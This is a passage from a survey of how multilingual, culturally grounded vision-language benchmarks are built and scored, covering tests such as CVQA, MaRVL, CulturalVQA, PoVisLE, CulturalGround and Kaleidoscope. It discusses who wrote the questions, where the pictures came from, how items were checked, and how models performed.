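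Some of the VAANI questions show that they were derived from a text. One asks how many windows "are mentioned in the described scene", and others ask about the number of trains or which animal is in a house. The team attributed 16% of GPT-4.1's mistakes on the Telugu part to missing knowledge of India and another 16% to a failure to interpret the scene in its Indian context. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in visual perception.

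### Swapping each picture for a local equivalent

All these tests start with a local picture and create text for it. A test maker could instead keep the English question and find an equivalent local picture, which would keep the questions parallel across languages. Film studios already do something similar. In the Japanese version of *Inside Out*, bell peppers replace broccoli as the vegetable that children dislike.

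Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, tried three ways of automating this for Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, Portugal, Turkey and the United States:

- An image editor received the picture and an instruction to make it culturally relevant to the country.
- A model captioned the picture, GPT-3.5 adapted the caption to the country, and an image editor changed the picture to match.
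- The same two models produced an adapted caption, and a search engine used it to find an existing picture on websites with the country's domain, such as ".in" for India.

People from each country rated the results for about 600 pictures of single things, such as a food or a bird. A replacement succeeded if it differed visibly from the original, stayed in the same category and looked more local. The best method succeeded on only 5% of the pictures for Nigeria and 30% for Japan. On 100 pictures from mathematics worksheets and children's stories, where the replacement also had to fit the exercise or the story, no method succeeded on any picture for Portugal, and the best method succeeded on 10 to 15% for some other countries.

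The direct editor often pasted flag colours onto objects, or added Mount Fuji and cherry blossom to pictures meant for Japan. One Turkish rater noticed that many of the edited pictures contained turkeys. Such stereotypes scored highly on an automatic measure of cultural relevance, so a test maker could not have used it to filter them out.

The image models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones, such as the generator behind JMMMU-Pro, would draw far better pictures. Deciding what counts as equivalent is a harder problem. One of the successes replaced the cherries in a counting exercise with flowers, which works because only the number matters. The same replacement would not work if the question were "What fruit is this?" Bell peppers can replace broccoli as a disliked vegetable, but not in a question about shape.

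An object in a picture may also have several good replacements. *Towards Automatic Evaluation for Image Transcreation* (Khanuja, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adapting an American picture for Japan, where either a bell pepper or a radish could replace broccoli. Two test makers could choose differently and end up with questions of different difficulty. The paper's automatic measures of cultural relevance, meaning and visual similarity agreed fairly well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.87, but none of them checks that the answer to a particular question has stayed the same.

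More recent work on adapting memes has the same limitation for benchmarks. *TransMeme* (2026) adds a component that checks each draft and requests revisions, and *Beyond Translation* (2026) rates cultural fit separately from whether the meme keeps its intent. Keeping the intent is not enough for a benchmark, because its answer key must still be correct.

### Who wrote what, and in which language

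Labels are a poor guide to these tests. Chigrupaatii and colleagues compare multilingual benchmarks in a table with a column for "culturally sourced" data, and give the same tick to MaXM, CVQA and their own test. Yet local contributors wrote CVQA's questions, while a model wrote most of MaXM's in English. It is more useful to trace each part of an item back to its author:

| Test | Who chose the pictures | First text about the picture | Who wrote the questions |
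|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmodal-3600 | A program, mostly by GPS position | Native captions | Nobody (captions only) |
| MaXM | The same program | The same native captions | Mostly a model, in English |
| IndicVisionBench | Volunteers and cultural experts | Keywords, which a model expanded in English | A model, in English |
| HinTel-AlignBench, VAANI part | The team, from an Indian collection | Native captions | A model, from the captions |

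The last column matters most for testing local knowledge. Reviewers can fix a question's grammar or delete the question, but they rarely replace it with one the model would not have generated. When a paper claims that people verified its test, readers should therefore check what those people were allowed to change and how many items they rejected.

It also helps to read 50 questions with their pictures and note what each answer requires. If most are about colours, counts and common objects, the test can show whether a model can handle pictures of a street in Hyderabad. Testing whether it knows which festival the people there are celebrating requires a question written by someone who knows the festival.

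## Collecting pictures and questions from local people

Someone who knows a festival can write questions about it that neither a translator nor a question generator would produce. Turning that knowledge into a test means deciding what each part covers, whom to recruit, where to get the pictures, what counts as a good question, how to check the questions and how to publish the result. MaRVL (2021), CVQA and CulturalVQA (both 2024) and the Polish test PoVisLE (August 2026) differ in these choices, and some report what went wrong.

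### Choosing the concepts before the pictures

Even when local people choose the pictures, they may be working from a foreign list of things to look for. ImageNet, a large picture collection that shaped much of computer vision, took its categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database. In its best-known version, 147 of the 1,000 categories are kinds of dog. NLVR2, an English test, borrowed categories from ImageNet. Each example has two web photographs and a sentence, and the model must say whether the sentence is true of them. According to *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024), NLVR2 has 107,292 examples.

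Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, kept NLVR2's task but had native speakers supply the list as well. Their test, MaRVL, covers Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. They built it in five steps:

1. The team took 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that compares languages around the world. Using the same fields everywhere keeps the five parts comparable.
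2. Five native speakers per language named 5 to 10 things in each field, usually by giving a Wikipedia page. The things had to be concrete and common, which kept out rarities from folklore. The team kept the five most popular in each field, provided that at least two people had named them. This left 86 to 96 concepts per language.
3. Native speakers collected 12 pictures of each concept from the web, choosing ones that looked typical of the places where people speak the language. The team dropped concepts with fewer than eight usable pictures.
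4. The team drew eight pictures of a concept at random and put them into four pairs. A professional linguist, also a native speaker, wrote one sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. A model therefore gains nothing by judging the sentence without the pictures.
5. Other native speakers labelled the pairs without seeing the writer's answers, and the writer revised the sentences on which they disagreed.

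The finished test has 5,670 examples. About a fifth of the concepts are missing from the English WordNet, including Turkish oil wrestling and the dosa, an Indian pancake. The share ranges from 8% for Swahili to 30% for Tamil. A new group of native speakers labelled a sample and agreed with the answer key 96% of the time.

Liu and colleagues trained two multilingual models on the English NLVR2 examples. The models scored about 73% on NLVR2 but averaged 54% and 56% on MaRVL, where guessing gives 50%. The team used Mandarin to measure the effects of content and language separately. When people translated MaRVL's Mandarin sentences into English, seven models scored about 10 points lower on them than on NLVR2, so unfamiliar content accounts for about 10 points. When people translated 1,000 NLVR2 examples into Mandarin, the two multilingual models lost 16 points, which is the effect of the language.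 The two losses add up to more than the whole drop, probably because a true-or-false score has little room to fall below 50%.

The models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. Testing a model on local questions in English and on English questions in the local language shows whether it is struggling with the language or the local content.

MaRVL's weakness is that its sentences rarely require local knowledge. One Tamil example requires deciding whether more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull in one of the photographs. The pictures show jallikattu, a sport from a Tamil festival, but someone who has never heard of it can still count the players in yellow shirts. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and introduces CulturalVQA, which, like CVQA, includes direct questions about customs.

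### Deciding what one part of the test covers

For CVQA, Romero and colleagues divided the test into pairs of a country and a language. Dividing it by language alone would have put Mexico and Spain together, and dividing it by country alone would have left no place for Javanese. There are 39 pairs, covering 30 countries and 31 languages. Spanish appears in seven countries, and Indonesia has four languages. (An earlier release had 9,044 questions from 28 countries, and some papers still quote those figures.)

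Each pair has at least 200 questions. With 200 questions, the score of a model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so two models must score about 10 points apart on a single pair for the difference to be clear. That is enough to show that a model is weak in Mongolian, but not to choose between two similar models for use in Mongolia.

A team facing this choice can cover one country in depth. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) does this for Poland, which already had a picture test made from its national exams. PoVisLE has nearly twelve times as many questions about Poland as CVQA's minimum for each country-language pair.

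| Test | One part covers | Pictures | Questions | Language of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRVL | A language (5) | 4,914 | 5,670 | Local |
| CVQA | A country and a language (39) | 5,239 | 10,374 | Local and English |
| CulturalVQA | A country (11) | 2,328 | 2,378 | English |
| PoVisLE | Poland | 1,117 | 2,366 | Polish |

CulturalVQA is in English because Awal and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge of a culture separately from skill in its language. They chose countries from different groups in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and deliberately included many African and Islamic countries, which other datasets cover poorly.

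Treating a whole country as one culture caused a problem in Nigeria, where one question asked for the local name of the thing people in a picture are beating. The answers included "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums", and Awal and colleagues trace the two local names to Yoruba and Igbo culture. Under CVQA's system, Yoruba and Igbo speakers would have written separate parts of the benchmark.

### Recruiting and paying contributors

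Awal and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the makers of the English VQA dataset had found their workers. They spent about a month refining the instructions in trial rounds in India. When they tried to expand to other countries, they found almost no active workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, even in Germany, France and Japan. The work they received was often poor because they could not give workers feedback quickly enough, and they discarded much of it.

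They turned instead to Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and to the staff and students of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Sixty-six people took part, between 4 and 11 for each country. All were natives of the country or had lived there for at least 18 years. The team paid them $10 to $15 an hour, including for work it did not use.

Romero and colleagues started with such networks, looking for contributors among linguists and language-technology researchers. They set up a team of at most three people, including a leader, for each pair. Contributors who produced 100 validated questions or managed several pairs became co-authors of the paper, which they describe as the only compensation. Romero and colleagues had no grant and paid the project's expenses from university start-up funds. Collection ran from 2023 to 2024.

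Offering co-authorship brought in contributors who speak Breton, Minangkabau and other languages rarely found on commercial platforms, but it also selects for people who want publication credit. Of the 76 contributors, 36 answered a questionnaire. About 89% of these respondents had lived in the country for more than 16 years, but most were between 18 and 30, and only about a third were women. A test written mainly by young academics may include few questions about what farmers or grandparents know.

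Liu and colleagues paid £15 to £20 an hour for work on MaRVL, but could find only two to four qualified caption writers per language. They hired the writers through a website for professional translators, and nearly all the people hired there lived in countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Turkey. Workers hired through Prolific, a site for research participants, lived mostly in North America and Western Europe. A native Tamil speaker in Toronto may have a different idea of what is common in Tamil Nadu than one who lives there.

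For PoVisLE, two people with a background in linguistics did most of the writing under the supervision of a third. Another 13 contributed their own pictures to widen the regional range. (The paper's main text gives this number as 12, but its appendix gives it as 13.) The 16 people, none of them over 40, come from 11 of Poland's 16 provinces, but 11 people listed the province around Warsaw as the place where they had since lived, studied or worked.

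The papers on these four tests do not give total hours or costs, which makes budgeting difficult. The clearest figure for comparable work is from MTVQA, which cost about $90,000 for 28,607 question-answer pairs, or roughly $3 each. Its questions mostly require reading a sign or a menu, and questions about customs probably take longer to write. At CVQA's rate of 100 questions per co-author, two committed people can produce the minimum for one country-language pair.

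### Finding the pictures

Romero and colleagues strongly recommended that contributors use their own photographs, or ones donated by family and friends, to avoid data leakage. Developers train models on pictures from the web and the text around them, so a model may recognise a well-known photograph of a temple by remembering its caption, without knowing what the temple looks like from the street. This is less likely with a photograph from somebody's phone, which usually has no caption online.

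Contributors did not always have their own pictures, because few people have photographed a film star or a monument at the other end of the country. They could then use freely licensed pictures from a few sites, including Wikimedia Commons, Flickr and Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes around the world. The food category had the most personal photographs, and the public figures and popular culture category had the fewest. Contributors blurred private people's faces, number plates and any text that gave away the answer. The team deleted hidden data such as the location.

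The scores give only weak support for the leakage theory. With English questions, the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.8% on personal photographs and 49.7% on web pictures, a difference that could be due to chance. With questions in the local languages, the gap was 3.2 points. Other models showed little difference, and one or two did slightly better on the personal photographs. Models also scored among their lowest on food, so personal photographs might have produced lower scores even if no model had been trained on the web pictures. Private pictures are still a sensible precaution, because a test maker usually can't find out what a model was trained on.

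CulturalVQA collected its pictures automatically from the web. The pictures came from the source pages linked in CANDLE, a set of 1.1 million statements about customs. Programs removed banners, logos and tiny images, then dropped pictures that did not match the statement well enough. The contributors could skip any picture that was irrelevant or unfamiliar, and they discarded 19.64% of those they saw.

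This method is quick, but all the pages are in English. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that such pages mostly show popular things from well-represented cultures. An Iranian contributor could write only about the parts of Iranian life pictured on English-language websites.

Contributors to PoVisLE first chose their own pictures, 39.5% of which came from their private collections. Kołos and colleagues worried that people would favour their own region and interests, so in a second phase they assigned contributors pictures from Poland-related categories on Wikimedia Commons. Contributors could reject a picture, or mark it as suitable but outside their knowledge so that somebody else would take it.

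Finally, where one picture had several questions, a program suggested similar pictures, and a person decided whether any of them fitted one of the questions. This raised the number of pictures from 790 to 1,117 without adding questions. In the finished PoVisLE test, 29% of the pictures come from the contributors and 70% from Wikimedia Commons, which is public, so models may have been trained on them.

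### Writing the questions

CVQA's contributors wrote up to three questions about each picture, with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The instructions set out three main requirements:

- The question must need the picture. One example uses the Mama Negra, a festival in Ecuador. "In which month is this celebration held?" is acceptable, but naming the festival in the question is not, because a model could then answer from memory.
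- It must have one answer. "Where is this monument located?" could mean the city, the province or the country, so the writer should ask for the city.
- It must make sense without the options, so that others can also use it as an open question. "What song is not performed by this musician?" fails, because nobody can answer it without seeing the list.

One sample picture shows a man standing in the middle of a road in Indonesia. The question, in Javanese, is what such a man is called, and the answer is "polisi cepek", someone who directs traffic unofficially for small change. The wrong options are a parking attendant, a travelling grocer and a pedicab driver. A translator working from COCO would have no reason to ask this. Alham Fikri Aji, who co-wrote CVQA, objects in *Cultural awareness in AI* (2025) that translated tests may contain questions that "aren't necessarily asked in that region".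 The article was published by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the project.

Contributors wrote every question in the local language and also translated it into English, whereas translated benchmarks usually start from English. This keeps part of the appeal of translated benchmarks, because the Javanese questions have parallel English versions, although they are not parallel to the Mongolian questions.

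Awal and colleagues tried using GPT-4 to write the questions for CulturalVQA before turning to human writers. By March 2024 they had a version for 12 countries, with questions that GPT-4 had written from statements about customs and from machine-generated descriptions of the pictures. GPT-4 then scored above 90% on the questions about India, Germany and Poland. The team found that a rough idea of the picture was enough to answer them, and discarded this approach.

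For the final version, contributors had to write questions that people from their own culture could easily answer but outsiders could not. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored 69.7% on the questions about India and 61.5% on those about Germany. The two versions also use different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but the drop in scores is large. It supports the warning about MaXM and IndicVisionBench, where models wrote most of the questions and people corrected them.

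CulturalVQA uses open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Up to five people answered each question in one to three words, using the local name for local things ("naan", not "Indian bread"). This avoids the problem of weak wrong options, but a model's answer may be worded differently from the human answers, so each one has to be judged as close enough or not. Awal and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges between 73% and 79% of the time.

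PoVisLE uses 7 categories with 29 subcategories. The categories include art, history, geography, traditions and the Polish language itself, with questions about idioms, spelling and regional words. Kołos and colleagues counted something as Polish culture if it is widely known in Poland or one of its regions, taught in schools, present in the media, or needed to understand a scene. They excluded knowledge that only a university course would give.

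They also encouraged questions that take several steps to answer. For "Which sport is this man's wife known for?", a model has to identify the man, then his wife, then her sport.

### Checking them

In CVQA, a second contributor from the same country-language pair reviewed every question and could edit it, comment on it or approve it. The most common faults were spelling and grammar mistakes, questions that were unrelated to the local culture or could be answered without the picture, and pictures from unsuitable sources. The organisers also spot-checked the work throughout, which mattered because they could not read most of the languages.

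Kołos and colleagues added checks with language models to a similar human review. In one check, models received the questions without the pictures, and the writers reworded or removed any the models could still answer. In another, 11 models received the picture and the options but no question. If the models picked the right option more than about 60% of the time, the writers made the wrong options more plausible or turned the item into an open question.

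The text-only check worked better than the image-only check. In the finished test, removing the pictures cut the best model's score from 71.5% to 31.8%, and most of what remained came from guessing yes-or-no answers. Removing the question lowered the same model's score on multiple-choice items only from 65.9% to 56.0%. If a picture shows a particular castle and only one option relates to it, a model can pick that option without seeing the question.

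Awal and colleagues also measured how well local people do by comparing each person's answer with the other answers to the same question, using the 1,455 questions with at least three answers. People from Iran agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda. Besides the differences between groups within a country, the Rwandan contributors often disagreed about places, such as where in the country a crop mainly grows. A model that scores 50% is therefore close to the human level on the Rwandan questions but far below it on the Iranian ones.

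### Publishing the test

Every picture in CVQA has its own licence. All the licences allow research, but some forbid commercial use, so a company has to filter the test before using it. The questions and answer key have been public since June 2024. This makes the test easy to use, but it also means the private photographs are no longer private, and developers can train on them by accident or on purpose.

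Kołos and colleagues guard against this by publishing 406 questions as samples and holding out the other 1,960 for final scoring. The published set underrepresents the difficult open questions, so scores on it are unlikely to match scores on the full test.

### How models have scored on CVQA

These are some of the average scores from 2024, in percent. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in the local language |
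|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 |
| M-CLIP (multilingual) | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The commercial models did about equally well in English and in the local languages, so most of their errors must come from a lack of knowledge or from misreading the picture. LLaVA-1.5 scored 14 points lower in the local languages than in English. On the Brazilian questions it fell from 60.7% in English to 51.2% in Portuguese, and on the Mongolian questions from 40.0% to 27.6%, which is close to guessing. When the team removed the answer options from the English questions, LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 49.6% to 30%.

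Romero and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.5% on VQAv2 but 48.9% on CVQA in English. (The CVQA score differs slightly from the one in their main results.) They conclude that culture-specific questions are hard even for the best open model.

Culture may not explain the whole gap of almost 30 points. LLaVA-1.5's training data included VQAv2 examples, which probably accounts for part of it. The model also scored only 50.0% on VizWiz, an English test with questions from blind people about their own photographs, and InstructBLIP did worse on VizWiz (34.5%) than on CVQA (47.8%).

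Small open models have made little progress on the test since then. In April 2026, Baiamonte and colleagues reported scores of about 48% to 50% for models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and about 44% for one built on Llama 3.2 3B. Adding their translated multilingual training data changed the Llama scores by about one point at most. The same data raised scores on MTVQA, the test of reading text in pictures, by 2 to 3 points. This suggests that translated training data helps a model with a language but adds little to its knowledge of the places where people speak that language.

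The strongest current models would probably do much better on CVQA than GPT-4o, which scored 75%. On JMMMU's Japanese questions, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, and within about a year Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%.

### Differences between countries in CulturalVQA

Awal and colleagues tested nine main models in 2024. GPT-4o had the highest average, 61.4%, and InternVL 1.5 was the best open model, with 46.2%.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
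|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| Canada | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| India | 69.7 | 53.9 |
| United States | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| Ethiopia | 56.4 | 26.6 |
| Rwanda | 46.4 | 28.7 |
| Nigeria | 43.3 | 33.9 |

The open model beat GPT-4o on questions about the United States but scored almost 30 points lower than it on questions about Ethiopia. Anyone who compared the two only on American questions would have thought the open model was at least as good.

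The low scores for Nigeria and Rwanda partly reflect how often people there disagreed, but GPT-4o still scored well below the human level in Nigeria. For example, when asked what coral beads signify in Nigerian culture, it identified them as coral beads instead of saying that they signify royalty. It also called an Iranian storyteller a dervish.

mBLIP is a multilingual version of BLIP-2 with a different language model and training data machine-translated into many languages. It averaged 24.5% on these English questions, against 36.4% for BLIP-2. The different language model may explain the gap, but training in more languages did not add enough knowledge of the countries to close it.

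### Scores on PoVisLE in 2026

PoVisLE has the most recent results of the four tests. Kołos and colleagues tested 16 models and model settings on the 1,960 held-out questions. They asked each multiple-choice question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted the answer as correct only if the model was right every time. Answers to open questions had to be spelled correctly, including accents and capital letters.

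| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B (made for Polish) | 36.9 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B (made for Polish) | 30.9 |
| Random guessing | 16.8 |

The team allowed the reasoning versions up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a limit of 64. Qwen gained 13 points from reasoning and scored below both commercial models without it, so the ranking does not show that Qwen knows more about Poland than they do.

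Kołos and colleagues also translated 465 of the questions into English and German and corrected the translations by hand. The best model scored 75.2% in Polish and 68.1% in English, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the same family, scored higher in English (47.0%) than in Polish (38.8%). The team suggests that weak models do better in a language that dominates their training data, while strong models make better use of the original wording. Translation also removes clues from questions about Polish idioms or grammar, so the English version is a slightly different test. A developer who tested only the small model would conclude that Polish users should write their questions in English, but this would be bad advice for users of the larger model.

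## Building items from encyclopedias, exam papers and web search

PoVisLE needed sixteen contributors for Poland alone. Test makers who want to cover many countries often start from existing material, such as encyclopedia entries, exam papers and photographs on websites. A program or a language model turns this material into questions, and people check some or all of them. This costs much less per question, but the test can cover only what encyclopedia editors, examiners and website owners chose to publish.

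### From an encyclopedia entry to a question

Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, describes each thing through properties and values that a program can read directly, such as "place of birth: Ulm". *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikidata to build CulturalGround, a collection of questions about 42 countries and regions in 39 languages. CulturalGround is training data, but the same steps would produce a test.

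One of their published examples is a Spanish question about the *castro*, a type of fortified settlement from before the Roman conquest. They made it as follows:

1. They chose 76 properties that suggest a connection with a culture, such as birthplace, religion and architectural style. They kept every entry that one of these properties ties to one of the 42 places, provided that it had a name or description in one of the 39 languages. The *castro* qualified through Spain.
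2. A program downloaded one to three pictures of each thing from Wikimedia Commons.
3. The program filled in a template. Wikidata gives "Castro culture" as the value of the property "culture", and the Spanish template for that property asks which culture "this entity" is associated with.
4. A language model rewrote the question in more natural Spanish. It now asks which culture or archaeological tradition people usually associate with this type of settlement. The instructions told the model not to reveal what the picture shows, so that nobody could answer without it.
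5. A vision-language model looked at the picture, question and answer together, and discarded the item if they did not fit.

The rewriting model also lengthened the answer. The template's answer was only that the *castro* belongs to an Iberian archaeological culture, and the model added that the settlements were fortified and pre-Roman. These additions are correct, but they mean the answer key no longer comes only from Wikidata.

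The filter's prompt repeatedly told the model to keep an item when in doubt, because models often don't recognise obscure things. A strict filter would have removed the entries that models know least about, but this lenient one let faults through. The published examples include two that a text-only check would have caught. An Indonesian question asks which country the singer Nina Nesbitt comes from, naming her despite the instructions, and a French one asks which language "the French actress" in the photograph speaks.

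The program and models produced 22 million questions with written answers, and about 14.2 million of them passed the filter. Another 6.6 million multiple-choice and true-or-false questions passed.

### What training on CulturalGround gained

Nyandwi and colleagues trained Pangea-7B, an open multilingual model, on a sample of 13 million written-answer and 5 million multiple-choice questions. They added 5.8 million general examples so that the model would keep its other skills.

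| Benchmark | Task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Questions by local people | 56.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| MaRVL | True-or-false sentences by native speakers | 78.7 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| ALM-Bench | Cultural knowledge in many languages | 59.9 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| MERLIN | Naming people and things in the news | 66.0 | 81.1 | 15.1 |
| MaXM | Questions made from captions | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.6 |
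| M3Exam | Exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 | 4.7 |
| XM100 | Captioning 100 pictures | 29.7 | 36.9 | 7.2 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 60.3 | 5.0 |

The average gain is 5.0 points including MERLIN and 3.3 without it. MERLIN's answers are the names of Wikidata entries, so what a model learns from CulturalGround helps it answer correctly. The team had also added 90,000 training examples in a similar format, made from news articles, after removing 4,575 that overlapped with MERLIN.

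About three quarters of the captioning gain comes from Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The original model scored zero in all four languages, probably because it wrote in the wrong language.

The model gained about two points on CVQA and MaRVL, where local people wrote the text. Baiamonte and colleagues gained slightly less on CVQA with translated training data, though they trained different models.

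The gains also varied by subject. The score on ALM-Bench's heritage questions rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, while the score on festivals barely changed. Wikidata has a property for a building's protected status but nothing comparable for what people do at a wedding. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains little about social norms, dialects or values.

### How unevenly the encyclopedia covers places and languages

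CulturalGround applied the same selection rule to every country, so its counts measure how unevenly Wikidata covers them. These are the numbers of entries with at least one picture:

| Country | Entries |
|---|---|
| Germany | 332,650 |
| France | 268,298 |
| Czechia | 110,384 |
| India | 29,574 |
| Indonesia | 9,026 |
| Nigeria | 2,519 |
| Ethiopia | 880 |
| Rwanda | 572 |

Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain together have 55% of the 1.9 million entries. The six African countries in the collection have 0.5%. Czechia, with about 11 million people, has nearly four times as many entries as India.

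These counts partly reflect what institutions and volunteers have catalogued. The largest categories include photographs and negatives for Brazil, historic buildings and paintings for the Netherlands, and railway and metro stations for China. A station with its own entry adds to a country's total whether or not people there consider it part of their culture.

Rwanda's 572 entries are still plenty for a test, as opposed to a training set. CVQA has as few as 200 questions for a country-language pair, and CulturalGround has 11,850 written-answer questions about Rwanda even after filtering. But it is hard to know whether Rwandans would expect each other to recognise the 572 things, and a count can't show this.

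The number of questions also varies widely by language. CulturalGround has 964,614 unfiltered written-answer questions in Irish, against 77,997 in Hindi and 3,975 in Amharic. Only 185,033 questions across all languages are about Ireland, so at least four fifths of the questions in Irish are about other countries. A German example is about a mosque in Egypt, and a Turkish one is about a clock tower in Bulgaria. Someone who wants a test in Irish about life in Ireland would have to select questions by country as well as by language.

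Nyandwi and colleagues limited the share of training questions sampled from the largest countries, which reduces Germany's weight but adds no information about Rwanda.

### A million questions about food

Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) also started from an encyclopedia to build *WorldCuisines*, but did more of the work by hand. They went through English Wikipedia's lists of dishes, dropped those not tied to a particular place, such as ice cream, and kept 2,414 dishes from 189 countries. Annotators chose pictures from Wikimedia Commons and recorded each dish's type, cuisine and place of origin.

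Some questions ask for the name of the dish in a picture, and others ask where it comes from. The team wrote the question templates in English, and people translated them into 30 languages and varieties, including polite and casual Javanese. A program chose the incorrect answers by comparing descriptions of the dishes. Two incorrect answers come from the same narrow category as the correct one, one from the same broad category, and one from any category.

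The dish names came from other language editions of Wikipedia, with English as the fallback. In a Japanese question about egg foo young, a Chinese omelette, two of the five options are in Japanese and the other three, "Hangtown fry", "Zucchini slice" and "Rolex", are in English.

WorldCuisines has 1,152,000 questions, but 1,080,000 of them are for training. The larger of its two tests has 60,000 questions, 15,000 of each of four kinds. Each kind uses about 500 pictures, with one question per picture in each of 30 languages. This makes the languages easy to compare, but 30 versions of a question about the same picture are not 30 independent questions. At a score of 88%, the standard error for each kind is therefore somewhere between 0.3 points, the figure for 15,000 independent questions, and 1.4 points, the figure for 500.

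These are the scores of two models from 2024, in percent:

| Question | GPT-4o, five options | GPT-4o, written answer | Llama 3.2 90B, five options | Llama 3.2 90B, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the dish | 88.5 | 21.9 | 77.7 | 16.9 |
| Name, with a helpful hint | 91.6 | 37.5 | 82.9 | 23.6 |
| Name, with a misleading hint | 82.3 | 14.8 | 64.0 | 10.9 |
| Place of origin | 66.5 | 37.1 | 67.9 | 31.3 |

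A helpful hint names the dish's country or cuisine, while a misleading one might mention yesterday's lunch at a Korean restaurant before asking about eggs Benedict. Llama's score fell by almost 14 points with misleading hints, although the pictures were the same.

GPT-4o scored 67 points lower when it had to write a dish's name than when it chose from five options. Some of this gap comes from strict marking, since the answer had to match a listed name in one of the languages. Winata and colleagues also suggest that models may struggle to write in less common languages even when they know the dish. Still, a user who photographs a dish in a restaurant has no options to choose from, so the multiple-choice score probably overstates how useful a model would be there.

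### How the English filter returns

Winata and colleagues required every dish to have its own English Wikipedia page, and they acknowledge that this limits coverage of some regions. CulturalGround had no such rule. In the places Nyandwi and colleagues examined, most entries had no Wikipedia page, so Wikidata covered more than Wikipedia did.

Later users can lose this advantage. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, studied whether small changes to a model's parameters can teach it to recognise a cultural object that it got wrong. They took most of their material from CulturalGround but kept only entries with an English Wikipedia page, because they needed a text about each object from which to write questions. They also removed unique things, such as individual people and railway stations, because they wanted types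 of object that a model could recognise in a new photograph.

CulturalBind also includes objects from a smaller collection that covers five languages, among them Swahili and Tamil. The full set has 1,090 concepts and 3,216 pictures. About 60% of the concepts come from Asia, 6% from Africa and 2% from South America.

This test was not translated from English, but its items still had to have an English article. An Ethiopian musical instrument with a long article in Amharic and none in English would be excluded, however well Ethiopians know it. Nikandrou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Marc Miquel-Ribé and David Laniado's 2018 comparison of 40 Wikipedia language editions as evidence of the gaps. Test makers can avoid this filter by starting from articles in the local language, but they then need someone who can read them.

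### Exam papers

Exam papers provide questions already written in the local language. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,911 multiple-choice questions in 18 languages, taken from school, university entrance and professional exams, including driving tests. About 55% of them need a picture.

Volunteers found the exam papers on government websites and in public question banks, and two people had to approve each exam and its licence. Programs, including GPT-4o, extracted the questions and pictures from the files, and people checked that each picture was paired with the right question. Two more people reviewed the result.

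Questions taken from exam papers avoid translation artifacts because teachers and examiners wrote them for people who speak the language. The pictures also come from the original papers, whereas the diagrams in Swastik R's Indian-language test kept their English labels.

But a question that a Telugu examiner wrote is not necessarily about Telugu culture. A circuit has the same resistance everywhere, and the audit of MMLU found hardly any culture-specific questions in science and mathematics. The pictures in Kaleidoscope suggest how much of it is of this kind:

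| Type of picture | Questions |
|---|---|
| Figures | 6,178 |
| Diagrams | 2,182 |
| Graphs | 733 |
| Photographs | 631 |
| Tables | 597 |
| Formulas | 487 |
| Maps | 392 |
| Text | 257 |

Photographs make up 5.5% of the pictures, so the test can show little about whether a model recognises local food or clothing. Some questions in history, geography or sociology surely need local knowledge, but a test maker would have to pick them out from the rest.

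The mix of subjects also makes languages hard to compare. Eight of the 18 languages have only one subject each, usually a broad one such as mathematics or engineering. On questions with pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.4% in sociology and 44.4% in mathematics. Models did best in Lithuanian, ahead of languages with far more training data. The team attributes this to the Lithuanian exam papers being mostly about the humanities and social sciences.

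Salazar and colleagues also tested how much a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, relied on the pictures by removing them. Its score on the picture questions fell only from 36.9% to 33.4%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can hardly read diagrams loses little without them, so the small drop doesn't show that the pictures are unnecessary. A stronger model would give a more useful check.

### Searching the web by country

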